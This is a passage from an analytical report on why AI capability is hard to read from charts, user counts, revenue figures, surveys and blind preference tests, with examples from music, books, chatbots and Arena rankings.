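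South Korea has a rare count of more careful attempts. Applications to the Korea Music Copyright Association to register AI-assisted songs rose from 133 to 759 in a year, Pyo reports. The association has received a total of 892 and registered none of them. Besides MEOMURU's ballad, one other AI-assisted song is known to have entered Melon's Top 100, "Forest of the Heart" by Joseon HipHop, which peaked at number 89. The applications are a poor denominator for calculating how often such songs chart, because MEOMURU's song is not registered with the association and many other people who make AI-assisted songs in Korea have probably never applied.

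### Books

It is harder to tell whether a machine-written novel has already made the New York Times list. Deezer's detector works by finding the acoustic traces a model leaves in a recording. Prose carries fewer traces, especially after an author has revised it. The makers of "Rubberz" denied using AI for two months, and the case against them relied heavily on a file name and an audio detector. A novelist who rewrote a model's draft and didn't disclose it might never be found out.

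Even a confirmed case could be hard to interpret. If a famous novelist secretly published an AI-written book, it would probably become a bestseller whatever its merits, since readers buy such books for the author's name. A very good AI novel by an unknown author might sell poorly, because publishers might turn it down and a self-published book has few ways into bookshops. Strong sales would be informative if the author were unknown, the book had no unusual publicity, and readers did not know that AI had written it.

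Smaller lists are easier to reach, even for a book with no merit. In June 2023 Vice reported that dozens of AI-generated books of nonsense had appeared among Amazon's bestselling young adult romances for the Kindle. Amazon pays authors in its subscription service for each page read, so automated accounts may have paged through the books to earn money. Whatever the cause, hardly anyone could have enjoyed the books, but their list positions alone would have suggested, three years before "Rubberz", that AI could write popular romances.

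### What the charts will count

Chart compilers are changing their rules about AI, which will alter how many AI songs appear on the charts even if the music generators stay the same.

Melon, Genie Music and FLO, three large Korean services, already reject songs generated from prompts alone. However capable Suno becomes, a song it makes unaided can't reach number one on Melon unless someone deceives the platform. Melon's chart therefore can't provide an honest example of the unaided work that the survey milestone asks about.

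Other charts set a stricter test. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece by Steve Canfield, describes the principles that the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents record companies worldwide, began applying on 30 July. They cover the official charts IFPI manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. A recording made with generative AI qualifies only if the AI service was authorised and lawful, the track is "substantially human made", and there is no sign of chart manipulation.

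Two of these conditions have nothing to do with how good the song is or how well the AI works. A song from a generator trained without permission fails, while an identical song from a licensed generator could pass. The major record companies, which proposed the principles, also have a stake in the matter because they sued Suno and another music generator, Udio, in 2024 for training on their recordings without consent. ArtistDirect reports that Warner has since settled with both companies, and Universal with Udio.

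From the end of August 2026, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) charts accept a track only if people wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the main instruments. The "Like a Prayer" remake appears to fail that test because its vocals are AI-generated. It could disappear from the chart even if just as many people kept listening to it, and someone who followed only the chart might think Australians had lost interest in AI music.

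In a similar case in January, IFPI's Swedish branch barred "Jag vet, du är inte min", by the AI artist Jacub, from the national chart because AI had generated most of it. The song's makers answered that human songwriters and producers had guided the whole process. Canfield points out that nobody can check such a claim. Billboard uses Deezer's detector to identify AI recordings on its charts, but no detector can tell whether a person or a model wrote a melody that a human singer performed.

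A music industry scheme proposed by eight organisations in July would label a track "AI" if a model made the lead vocal, a key instrumental part or the whole recording, and "ai" if people performed it but a model helped with some expressive element. The scheme does not cover lyrics or composition, although the tags Apple Music introduced in March do cover composition. Under the scheme, a hit that AI wrote and a human sang could carry no label, so the count of AI songs on the charts is likely to be too low.

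Strict rules also give musicians a reason to hide their use of AI. For two months, Fenix Flexin denied using it when he risked only embarrassment. A singer who would lose a chart place by admitting it has even more reason to hide it. If the number of acknowledged AI songs falls, it could be because musicians use AI less, because the rules exclude more songs, or because more people hide their use.

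Chart rules that don't mention AI can also affect how AI songs rank. Billboard will count YouTube streams again from 2027, according to Stereogum's *YouTube Streams Will Once Again Count Toward Billboard Charts* (2026). In Korea, MEOMURU's ballad led YouTube's music video chart about two months before it led Melon's chart. If AI songs in America also tend to spread through video, they may rank higher on Billboard's charts in 2027 than they would have in 2026, even if the songs and the number of people who like them stay the same.

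## Users, revenue and market share of AI products

A chatbot can't succeed because of one lucky output, so its user numbers and revenue partly reflect its capability. They also depend on where the company places the product, what it charges, what is in the news and how users and revenue are counted.

### Counting users

ChatGPT and Meta AI are each reported to have a billion monthly users, but the two figures count different things. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) gives an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower, which counts people who use ChatGPT's own app. Meta AI's billion probably comes from people who encounter the assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Epoch AI couldn't tell how many of them chose to use Meta AI and how many triggered it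 once by accident.

Accidental use could inflate the user count of Meta's AI assistant. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said 3.64 billion people use the company's apps daily. If one in 20 of them opened the assistant by mistake once a month, those mistakes alone would account for 182 million monthly users.

Epoch AI also polled American adults with Blue Rose Research. About 35 percent of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24 percent had used Google's Gemini, while far fewer had used Meta AI. The poll can't establish how many people use Meta AI worldwide, because WhatsApp, which includes Meta AI, is much more popular outside the United States.

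Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 Meta AI had 17.7 percent of the daily users of chatbot apps in America, ranking second, just ahead of Gemini with 17.2 percent. Adam Blacker, who wrote the brief, did not think Meta AI really had more users than Gemini, since people reach Gemini in many ways besides its phone app. Meta AI's users also spent far less time in its app than its rivals' users spent in theirs, and its churn, the rate at which users leave, had risen to 53 percent.

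Market shares depend on which products an analyst includes. In Apptopia's May brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Gemini had about a quarter of the American market, but the brief seems to have left out Meta AI. Leaving Meta AI out of the September brief as well would raise Gemini's share from 17.2 to about 21 percent (17.2 / 0.823). Nearly half of Gemini's apparent fall since the spring therefore seems to come from the addition of Meta AI.

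Daily American users of Microsoft's consumer Copilot phone app fell 84 percent between March and July 2026, from 1.1 million to 181,000. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and controls the defaults on most personal computers, but it does not control them on phones. In August it merged the consumer app into the one for businesses, so the consumer app's user count now drops to zero although the assistant still exists. The decline is poor evidence about the underlying model, since Microsoft built Copilot on models from OpenAI, whose own app stayed in first place.

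Ranking AI products by a different measure of use can reverse their order. Fortune (2026) reports Apptopia's estimate that in January Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had fewer app users than its rivals but the longest average time per daily user, 34.7 minutes. People may have trusted Claude with bigger tasks, or it may have attracted mostly heavy users. Time spent isn't a better measure of quality than user numbers, because people might need less time with an assistant that gives better answers.

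Website visits can also be a misleading measure of adoption. ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period. Epoch AI suggests that people were moving from the website to the phone app, which the traffic figures leave out.

### App-store rankings

An app-store chart mainly reflects recent downloads, so an app that almost everybody already has can rank below one that many people are trying for the first time. A news story can lead many people to try an app in the same week.

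In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's free chatbot reached the top of the American App Store, about a week after the company released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 was close in ability to the best reasoning model OpenAI sold at the time. But OpenAI's model was available only to paying subscribers, and newspapers around the world treated a cheap Chinese rival as a sensation. The chart position therefore doesn't show how much of the chatbot's popularity came from the model's ability rather than from its price and the publicity.

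Claude's rise a year later had less to do with capability. It ranked 42nd on the American App Store chart at the turn of the year and first by 1 March 2026. 9to5Mac's *Claude hits #1 on the App Store as users rally* states that no new feature or capability explains the jump. Claude first entered the top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl, according to another 9to5Mac report. Two weeks later, Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use of its model, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

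Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that people on social media then urged one another to delete ChatGPT, and that Claude overtook it the next day. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts OpenAI's contract at $200 million. Customers who switched in protest were judging the companies' conduct, which may be a good reason to switch but isn't evidence of which chatbot works better. Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon* reports that in Germany, Claude ranked first in Apple's store while ChatGPT still ranked first in Google's.

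Later usage is better evidence about the product. Claude's share of daily users of American chatbot apps rose from 1.3 percent in December 2025 to 16.6 percent in July 2026. By August its monthly downloads were 57 percent below their March peak, but its share was still 14.4 percent, which suggests that many of the people who came in March had stayed. They resemble the search users who kept Bing after researchers paid them to try it. Anthropic also released new models in those months, so the publicity can't explain all of the later gain. The Chinese chatbot Kimi had a briefer success that summer, passing Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Copilot in daily American downloads, but a month later it was no longer a contender.

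The next surge followed Meta's September 2026 release of Muse, an app with an AI agent that shops and connects to its users' email and calendars. By 18 September it had displaced ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States (Hall 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*). By the start of October it had passed 5 million downloads (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives weekly users counted in two ways, and Zuckerberg gave two further figures on Meta's earnings call.

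| What is counted | Muse's audience |
|---|---|
| Downloads, by 1 October | More than 5 million |
| People who use it in some way each week, a few weeks after launch | More than 4 million |
| People who give it at least one prompt a week, a few weeks after launch | More than 3 million |
| People in the US and Canada who have set up an agent, by 21 October | More than 10 million |
| People who use it on a given day, by 21 October (25 percent of the row above) | About 2.5 million |

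Zuckerberg said Muse was number one almost every day for six weeks, but it had a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience. Muse took a month to reach five million downloads. People downloaded ChatGPT's app 1.9 billion times worldwide in the year to September 2025, or about five million times a day.

Zuckerberg also said that Muse's quality, engagement and retention improved when Meta gave it a new model, Muse Wonder. Comparing a product before and after a model change is a better indicator of capability than any chart, because the app, price and advertising can stay the same. However, he gave no figures, and he was speaking to investors, which gave him a reason to present the results favorably.

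### Revenue and profit

In September 2026, several news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure came from information for investors who wanted to compare the company directly with Anthropic, and the difference did not reflect a collapse in sales.

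The difference comes from sales through cloud providers. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share for some of them. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $30, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI, when it uses this method, would report $70, though each company is left with $70. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

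OpenAI's annualised revenue is 40 percent higher under one accounting method than under the other ($70 billion rather than $50 billion). Epoch AI estimated that this revenue was growing about 4.3-fold a year in 2025, and at that rate a 40 percent rise takes a little under three months. Someone comparing the two companies' published figures could therefore mistake an accounting difference for a lead of almost three months. The choice of method also affects the growth rate. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $19 billion in mid-December 2025, so by the following autumn it had grown 2.6-fold under one method and 3.7-fold under the other.

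Annualised revenue is also a projection. A company scales up its sales from a short period, such as a month, to a full year, so $1 billion in one month becomes $12 billion. This multiplies the effect of an unusually good month by twelve.

Revenue depends on price as much as on the number of customers. In July 2025 ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers, each paying at least $20 a month, for a total of at least $8.4 billion a year. They supplied at least 70 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the time. If OpenAI had charged $15 and kept the same subscribers, the same model would have earned at least $2.1 billion less a year. Subscription revenue also leaves out most people who find a model useful. In late February 2026 OpenAI had 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, so about 17 in 18 users were not paying for a subscription.

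Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on the purchases it helps arrange. More than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, and the average purchase is over $200. If the plan works, part of Muse's revenue will depend on whether people use it to buy groceries or more expensive things like sofas.

Profit is an even less direct measure of capability, because it also depends on what a company spends. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, reportedly adopted a test for AGI that required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A company that took in $150 billion, spent $30 billion on running its models and $40 billion on developing new ones would make $80 billion in profit and fail such a test. If it cut its development spending by $20 billion, it would pass with the same systems.

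Cheaper computing would also help Muse pass a profit test, though users might notice no difference in what the agent can do. Zuckerberg said that Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, and that he expects Meta to improve its cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year, enough to make Muse profitable once its revenue has grown. The phrase "able to generate" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft might have let OpenAI claim AGI before earning the money, but the two companies would then have had to argue about profit forecasts.

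An independent panel was later meant to verify any claim of AGI, and it would have had to judge the systems themselves. The companies no longer needed a definition of AGI once they stopped tying OpenAI's payments to its technology.

### Tokens and downloads

Many firms buy AI by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, so analysts can also measure a model's market share in tokens. OpenRouter, which lets programmers send requests to many companies' models, publishes such rankings. Axios reports that in OpenRouter's data for February 2026, twelve models ranked ahead of OpenAI. The Chinese company MiniMax had the top model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked fifth.

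At about the same time, 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT. The two facts are compatible because OpenRouter's totals exclude ChatGPT use and firms' direct purchases from OpenAI. Programmers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, so they respond quickly to price.

Free offers can quickly change usage rankings. Suppose that two equally good models each process 10 billion tokens a day, and that one of them becomes free for a month. If half of the other model's traffic moves over, the free model's share rises from 50 to 75 percent. The company behind it could present this as evidence that programmers prefer its model, although they switched only because it was free.

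Token counts also favour models that write long answers. If one model fixes a bug in 2,000 tokens and another needs 10,000, the second has five times the share for the same work. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models tend to write longer responses. Agents can use far more tokens, because they may work for hours on one request. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that by June 2026 its agent Codex produced 64 percent of the tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT. OpenAI concedes that tokens measure business value imperfectly, since the length of a response doesn't reliably show how much it is worth.

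Downloads are the usual measure of adoption for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A test server that fetches a fresh copy every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a researcher who uses one copy every day adds only one. A programming library may also download a particular model by default, so each new installation adds a download unless the programmer chooses another model. Many programmers will keep the default, as many search users did when researchers switched theirs to Bing.

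### What surveys ask

A survey can count people or firms instead of tokens, but its result depends on how the question is worded. From September 2023 to October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from about 5 percent at the start of 2024 to about 10 percent in late 2025.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10 to 17 percent in November 2025, when the Census Bureau changed its survey question to ask about use in "any of its business functions". The increase came from the new wording, which allowed firms that used AI for marketing, finance or administration to answer yes. It was larger than the increase from nearly two years of growth.

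European statisticians ask an even broader question, which covers eight specific technologies and any business purpose. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, only 21 percent use it in production processes and 35 percent in marketing and sales. Writing for the St. Louis Fed, Alexander Bick and other economists found that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. They applied this ratio to the American figure for early 2025 to estimate what a European questionnaire would have found in the United States.

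| American measure of AI use at work | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% |
| Same question, late 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function, from November 2025 | 17% |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, estimated from the European pattern, early 2025 | 34% |
| Workers using AI on the job | 35 to 40% |

The gap between 17 and 34 percent remains unexplained. Bick and his co-authors suspect that a list of eight technologies reminds respondents of uses they overlook when asked one general question. The European list also includes speech and image recognition, which some firms had years before chatbots, so a high European rate doesn't necessarily mean that firms have adopted recent models.

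Before the change, some observers took the low Census figure as evidence about AI itself. Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, cited it along with a poll of workers and judged that AI, with its current abilities and applications, had not yet taken off in American business. The Census survey draws on 1.2 million firms, so chance had little effect on the figure. The survey's wording was a confounder, and a larger sample would not have removed it.

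Managers don't always know when their staff use AI. In Epoch AI's poll, 36 percent of the people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18 percent said that their job provided access to a chatbot. Many of the others who used it for work were presumably using free or personal accounts.

The measured adoption rate also depends on whether a survey counts firms or workers. If nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI and a tenth firm with 910 employees does, then 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the workers are at a firm that uses it. Bick and his co-authors attribute much of the higher adoption rate in some other surveys to weighting by number of workers.

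Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, measured adoption from company websites instead of questionnaires. They used a language model to judge from the websites of more than three million firms in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg which firms used AI. The share classified as users rose from 1 percent in 2016 to 12 percent in 2024. The model's classifications matched human judgments of the same websites well, but a website shows what a firm wants to tell its customers. A bakery that drafts its advertisements with ChatGPT probably doesn't mention it, while a consultancy that wants to look modern probably mentions AI prominently.

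### The same models in different hands

OpenAI's business customers have access to the same models but use them to very different extents, which suggests that capability does not largely determine use. Each month OpenAI ranks these firms by the number of tokens its models write per active user. In June 2026, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth.

Part of that ratio comes from the method, since sorting firms by token use and comparing the top with the middle will produce a gap. The change over time is more informative. The ratio was 2.6 in January and more than tripled in five months, while both groups had access to the same models. Better models may have helped widen the gap, since a firm that hands whole tasks to an agent gains more from a stronger model than one whose staff ask it occasional questions. The ratio also varied by industry, from 5.3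 in manufacturing to 11.7 in information and technology.

OpenAI attributes the difference to how firms set up the work. At the top firms, 21 percent of weekly users use plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9 percent at typical firms and 95 percent of OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI sells these tools, so it has a reason to present low use as a missed opportunity for customers. Still, its account fits the history of electric motors, which did little for factories that kept their old shafts and belts.

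Users' circumstances also predict AI use in independent data. Garbers and Gregory found that firms were more likely to use AI if they were larger or younger, were in knowledge-intensive industries or innovative cities, or had employees with data skills such as Python and SQL. These are correlations, and a firm may hire people with these skills because it has already decided to use AI.

Adoption also varies by country. When asked the narrow question about production, 7 percent of American firms reported using AI in early 2025, against about 4 percent in the European Union, where only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. American workers are also more likely than European workers to use AI on the job, and Bick and his co-authors attribute much of that gap to differences in the make-up of the workforce and how firms are managed.

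India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. India has about four times as many people, so a smaller share of Indians than Americans used the chatbot. Daily use in India had grown sevenfold in a year. Since Americans had access to the same chatbot, most of the difference in growth between the two countries must come from something other than the model, such as how many people had not yet started using it.

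### From activity to results

Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee a matching amount of finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match.

At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding and released 1.3 times as much software, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have been waste, and some may have improved the released programs in ways that a count of releases doesn't measure. Releases also have to wait for people to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and AI may not have made those people faster.

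AI appears to have nearly tripled what programmers could do if measured by activity, but to have added less than a third if measured by releases. Neither number measures the coding model's capability, because activity includes work that led nowhere and releases are delayed by everyone else involved. Downloads also depend on customers' limited attention, so 30 percent more programs may have competed for the same number of users.

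### Revenue and capability over time

Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its accounting, its brand and the defaults that favour it usually change slowly while its models improve quickly. Revenue is therefore most likely to track capability in this kind of comparison.

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI capability independently of the market, using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. OpenAI's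 annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to $50 billion in October 2026, a little more than threefold a year.

Any two quantities that both grow over the same two years will be correlated, whether or not they are connected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) uses a stricter test by scoring 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 94 percent by September.

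The best evidence for revenue as a signal of AI capability is that revenue and test scores both differed from forecasts in the same direction. Comparing them with forecasts removes the growth that people already expected. If customers had been buying mainly because of hype, revenue could have beaten its forecasts while test scores fell short of theirs.

The two companies' different accounting methods probably don't invalidate the result. Even if the July total was too high by a quarter, the true figure was $80 billion with five months left to reach $90 billion. But the evidence is limited to one surprise in revenue over one period at two companies. The two surprises may also share a cause. Investors put more money into AI than most people expected, which paid for better models and for the sales staff and data centres needed to serve more customers.

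The number of Americans using chatbot apps each day fell for three months in a row in the summer of 2026. By August it was 13.9 percent below its May peak, excluding Copilot. METR's results show no sign that the models were getting worse during that time. Apptopia considered whether a public backlash against AI had caused the decline, and noted that use was still growing year over year, though more slowly each month.

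Epoch AI's poll suggests another reason why user counts stop rising with capability. In the week before the poll, 58 percent of AI users had looked up information with AI, and only 18 percent had used it for technical tasks. People who want a fact or a recipe gain little when models progress from doing an hour's worth of programming to doing a day's worth. Businesses that use agents for this work gain a lot and pay for it, so revenue can keep rising with capability after user numbers level off.

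In the figures above, revenue tripled while the time horizon grew tenfold, so revenue has grown roughly as the square root of the time horizon. This rule could be used to infer one from the other only while models kept improving at the same pace. A doubling of OpenAI's revenue would then imply a fourfold increase in the time horizon. If progress stopped, revenue would probably keep growing for a while, as You and Bye argue, and the rule would wrongly imply that models were still improving. A price war could cause the opposite error by cutting revenue while models got better.

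## Blind comparisons and randomised exposure of AI work

A blind comparison removes the influence of price, publicity and default settings. People hear or read two works without knowing who made them and say which they prefer. The Music Lab experiment similarly measured a song's appeal among visitors who saw no download counts. The result still depends on which works the researchers compare and on who judges them.

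### Music

Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, compared 12 music generators with one another and with tracks by independent artists from the Jamendo catalogue. Through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, more than 2,500 listeners made 7,800 blind choices between pairs of clips. Two versions of Suno and one of Udio beat the human tracks. The published scores imply that the best of them, Suno v3.5, would win about 65 percent of its comparisons with Udio and about two thirds of those with the human tracks. (The figure for the human tracks assumes that all the scores add up to zero, which is the usual convention.)

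The researchers drew 100 descriptions at random, each combining three tags for things like genre, instrument or mood, and used whatever each generator produced, without selecting clips by ear. The result is therefore evidence of these generators' typical output, not just their best work. But the clips were instrumental and ten seconds long, and Jamendo's artists are not chart acts. The generators also date from 2024, so current ones are probably better.

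Other tests ask listeners to identify AI music rather than say what they like. In October 2025 the research company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether AI had fully generated each one. Deezer (2025), which commissioned the survey, announced that 97 percent failed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), two of the tracks were AI-generated rock and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

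If failing means getting at least one track wrong, the listeners did worse than chance, since coin tosses would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time. Something about these clips evidently misled people, and other clips might have given a very different figure. The survey also didn't measure which track people preferred, so it isn't evidence that AI music is as good as human music.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with human-made tracks from Jamendo. When the 308 listeners named one song in a pair as the AI song, they were right 53 percent of the time for random pairs, no better than guessing, and 66 percent of the time for pairs that sounded alike. Similar pairs may be easier because listeners can focus on the voice and sound quality instead of the genre. The random pairs came from only five AI songs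 and five human ones, and Reddit users presumably post the songs they are proud of.

### Fiction, poetry and pictures

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested AI fiction against the work of expert writers. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of each author's style. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time.

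The 28 writers and 516 other readers with college degrees judged pairs of excerpts without knowing who wrote them. The writers never judged their own excerpts. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI text. The figures for the models without extra training follow from the paper's odds ratios.

| AI text | Readers | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|
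| Instructions only | Trained writers | 27% | 29% |
| Instructions only | Other readers | 57% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Trained writers | 58% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Other readers | 70% | 80% |

Judgments of the AI writing therefore depended on who was reading and how the researchers had prepared the model. Someone who tested only the models that were given instructions, and asked only experts, would have concluded that AI was far behind. The non-expert readers hardly agreed about which text was better written, so their 70 percent averages very different tastes.

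Each fine-tuned model wrote a single excerpt for its author, so the result doesn't come from picking the best of several drafts. The comparison was also uneven because those models had trained on complete works, while the human writers had the 20 excerpts and the description. Both texts in each pair were imitations, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI version to the famous author's own prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a March 2026 New York Times quiz with a similar but weaker result, in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

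Readers in a blind experiment rated poems by an old AI model above poems by humans. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed this experiment, by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. Five were by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Eliot, and five were by ChatGPT 3.5 in the styles of other poets. On a seven-point scale for quality, the AI poems averaged 5.30 and the human ones 4.18. Few critics would conclude that ChatGPT 3.5 was a better poet than Shakespeare. The readers may have found its poems easier to understand, and blind ratings don't separate that from other merits.

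Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes a test in which 11,000 readers of the blog tried to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. Their median score was 60 percent, and the two pictures they most often named as their favourite were both AI-made. The organiser had kept only the best works on each side and excluded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands, and he warned that this made the test unrepresentative of AI images in general.

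Chen and colleagues found that AI pictures made up 55.6 percent of respondents' favourites and 52.2 percent of the other pictures the same people judged. Good human art and the best images AI hobbyists could supply were therefore nearly tied. The comparison doesn't show how many attempts the hobbyists needed, so it is evidence about skilled people using image generators more than about the generators alone.

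### The same work under another label

People still guess who made two works when the labels are removed. In the picture test, people judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. Either people like what they believe a person made, or they take their own enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Chen and colleagues could not tell from the answers alone which explanation was right.

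An experiment that changes only the label can measure the effect of belief about who made a work. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, 152 people heard four one-minute instrumental tracks. For each of two moods, one track was by Suno and one was by a professional producer. The researchers used Suno's first attempt without editing it. A third of the listeners saw correct labels, a third saw the labels swapped, and a third saw none.

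| Labels | Preferred the AI track, calm music | Preferred the AI track, upbeat music |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41% | 37% |
| None | 69% | 39% |
| Swapped, so that the AI track appeared as human work | 72% | 50% |

With calm music, a false label raised the AI track's support by 31 points. The difference between correct and swapped labels was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one pair of tracks for each mood. Everyone read a warning that some labels might be wrong, which may have weakened the effect. In the group without labels, 32 of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI track thought a person had composed it.

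Porter and Machery found a similar effect with poems. They told some participants that famous poets had written the poems and others that an AI program had. Ratings were 0.81 points higher with the poets' names, although the poets' fame must account for part of that gap. Without labels, the AI poems were rated 1.12 points higher than the poets' poems, so if the two effects simply add, accurate labels would remove most of that lead but not all of it. However, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri cite a 2021 study in which people disliked the idea of AI music but rated it no lower when they knew AI had made it.

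Most listeners assume that a person made a song unless someone tells them otherwise, so an undisclosed AI song benefits from the same belief as the wrongly labelled track. "Rubberz" climbed the charts while its makers denied using AI, whereas MEOMURU disclosed it. Comparing their chart positions would understate the appeal of the disclosed song, which did not have that advantage. If streaming services begin to label AI music prominently, its share of listening could fall even in a year when the generators improve.

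Labels also affect whether people listen at all, which a blind test can't measure because everyone has to hear both works. In Deezer's survey, 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening, and 66 percent said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. The figures total more than 100 percent, so some people must have said both, and such statements are a poor guide to behaviour. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that a much lower price might still lead readers to buy a book they know is AI-written.

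### Anonymous votes on chatbots

The best-known blind test of chatbots is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. The votes feed a public ranking.

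Arena's software chooses which two models appear, so a company can't gain votes by preinstalling its assistant or advertising during the Super Bowl. Because the comparison is blind, visitors can't favor a familiar name either. This removes the effect of brand and most of the effect of distribution, but the voters are still people who choose to visit the site and vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that differences between models explained only 9 percent of the variation in the scores of individual answers. One vote therefore reveals little about a model, and a ranking needs a great many votes.

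The layout of an answer also influences votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They compared the surface features of answers, after allowing for which model wrote each one. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 percent better odds of winning, or about 52.6 percent of the votes in an otherwise even contest. More varied vocabulary improved the odds by 17 percent and greater length by 8 percent.

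Small advantages like these can change a model's rank a lot when many models have similar scores. After Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily fairer, because a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may help a reader find the main point. The researchers compared both rankings with outside benchmarks, found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better, and recommend publishing the two side by side.

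Brand can also influence blind comparisons when users pick the two models themselves, as they did in 19 percent of the Compar:IA votes. *compar:IA* (2026) lists other influences that remain when names are hidden, such as how fast an answer appears and whether the voter reads both answers to the end. If voters' standards rise over time, as the title *We're Getting Pickier* suggests, an unchanged model could also get more "both are bad" votes each month.

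*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena gave a few preferred companies an advantage by letting them test several models privately and publish only the best score. In simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of votes against the lower-ranked one. The researchers also entered several variants on the real site and found that this could improve a ranking even when the variants were identical, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the model's true score.

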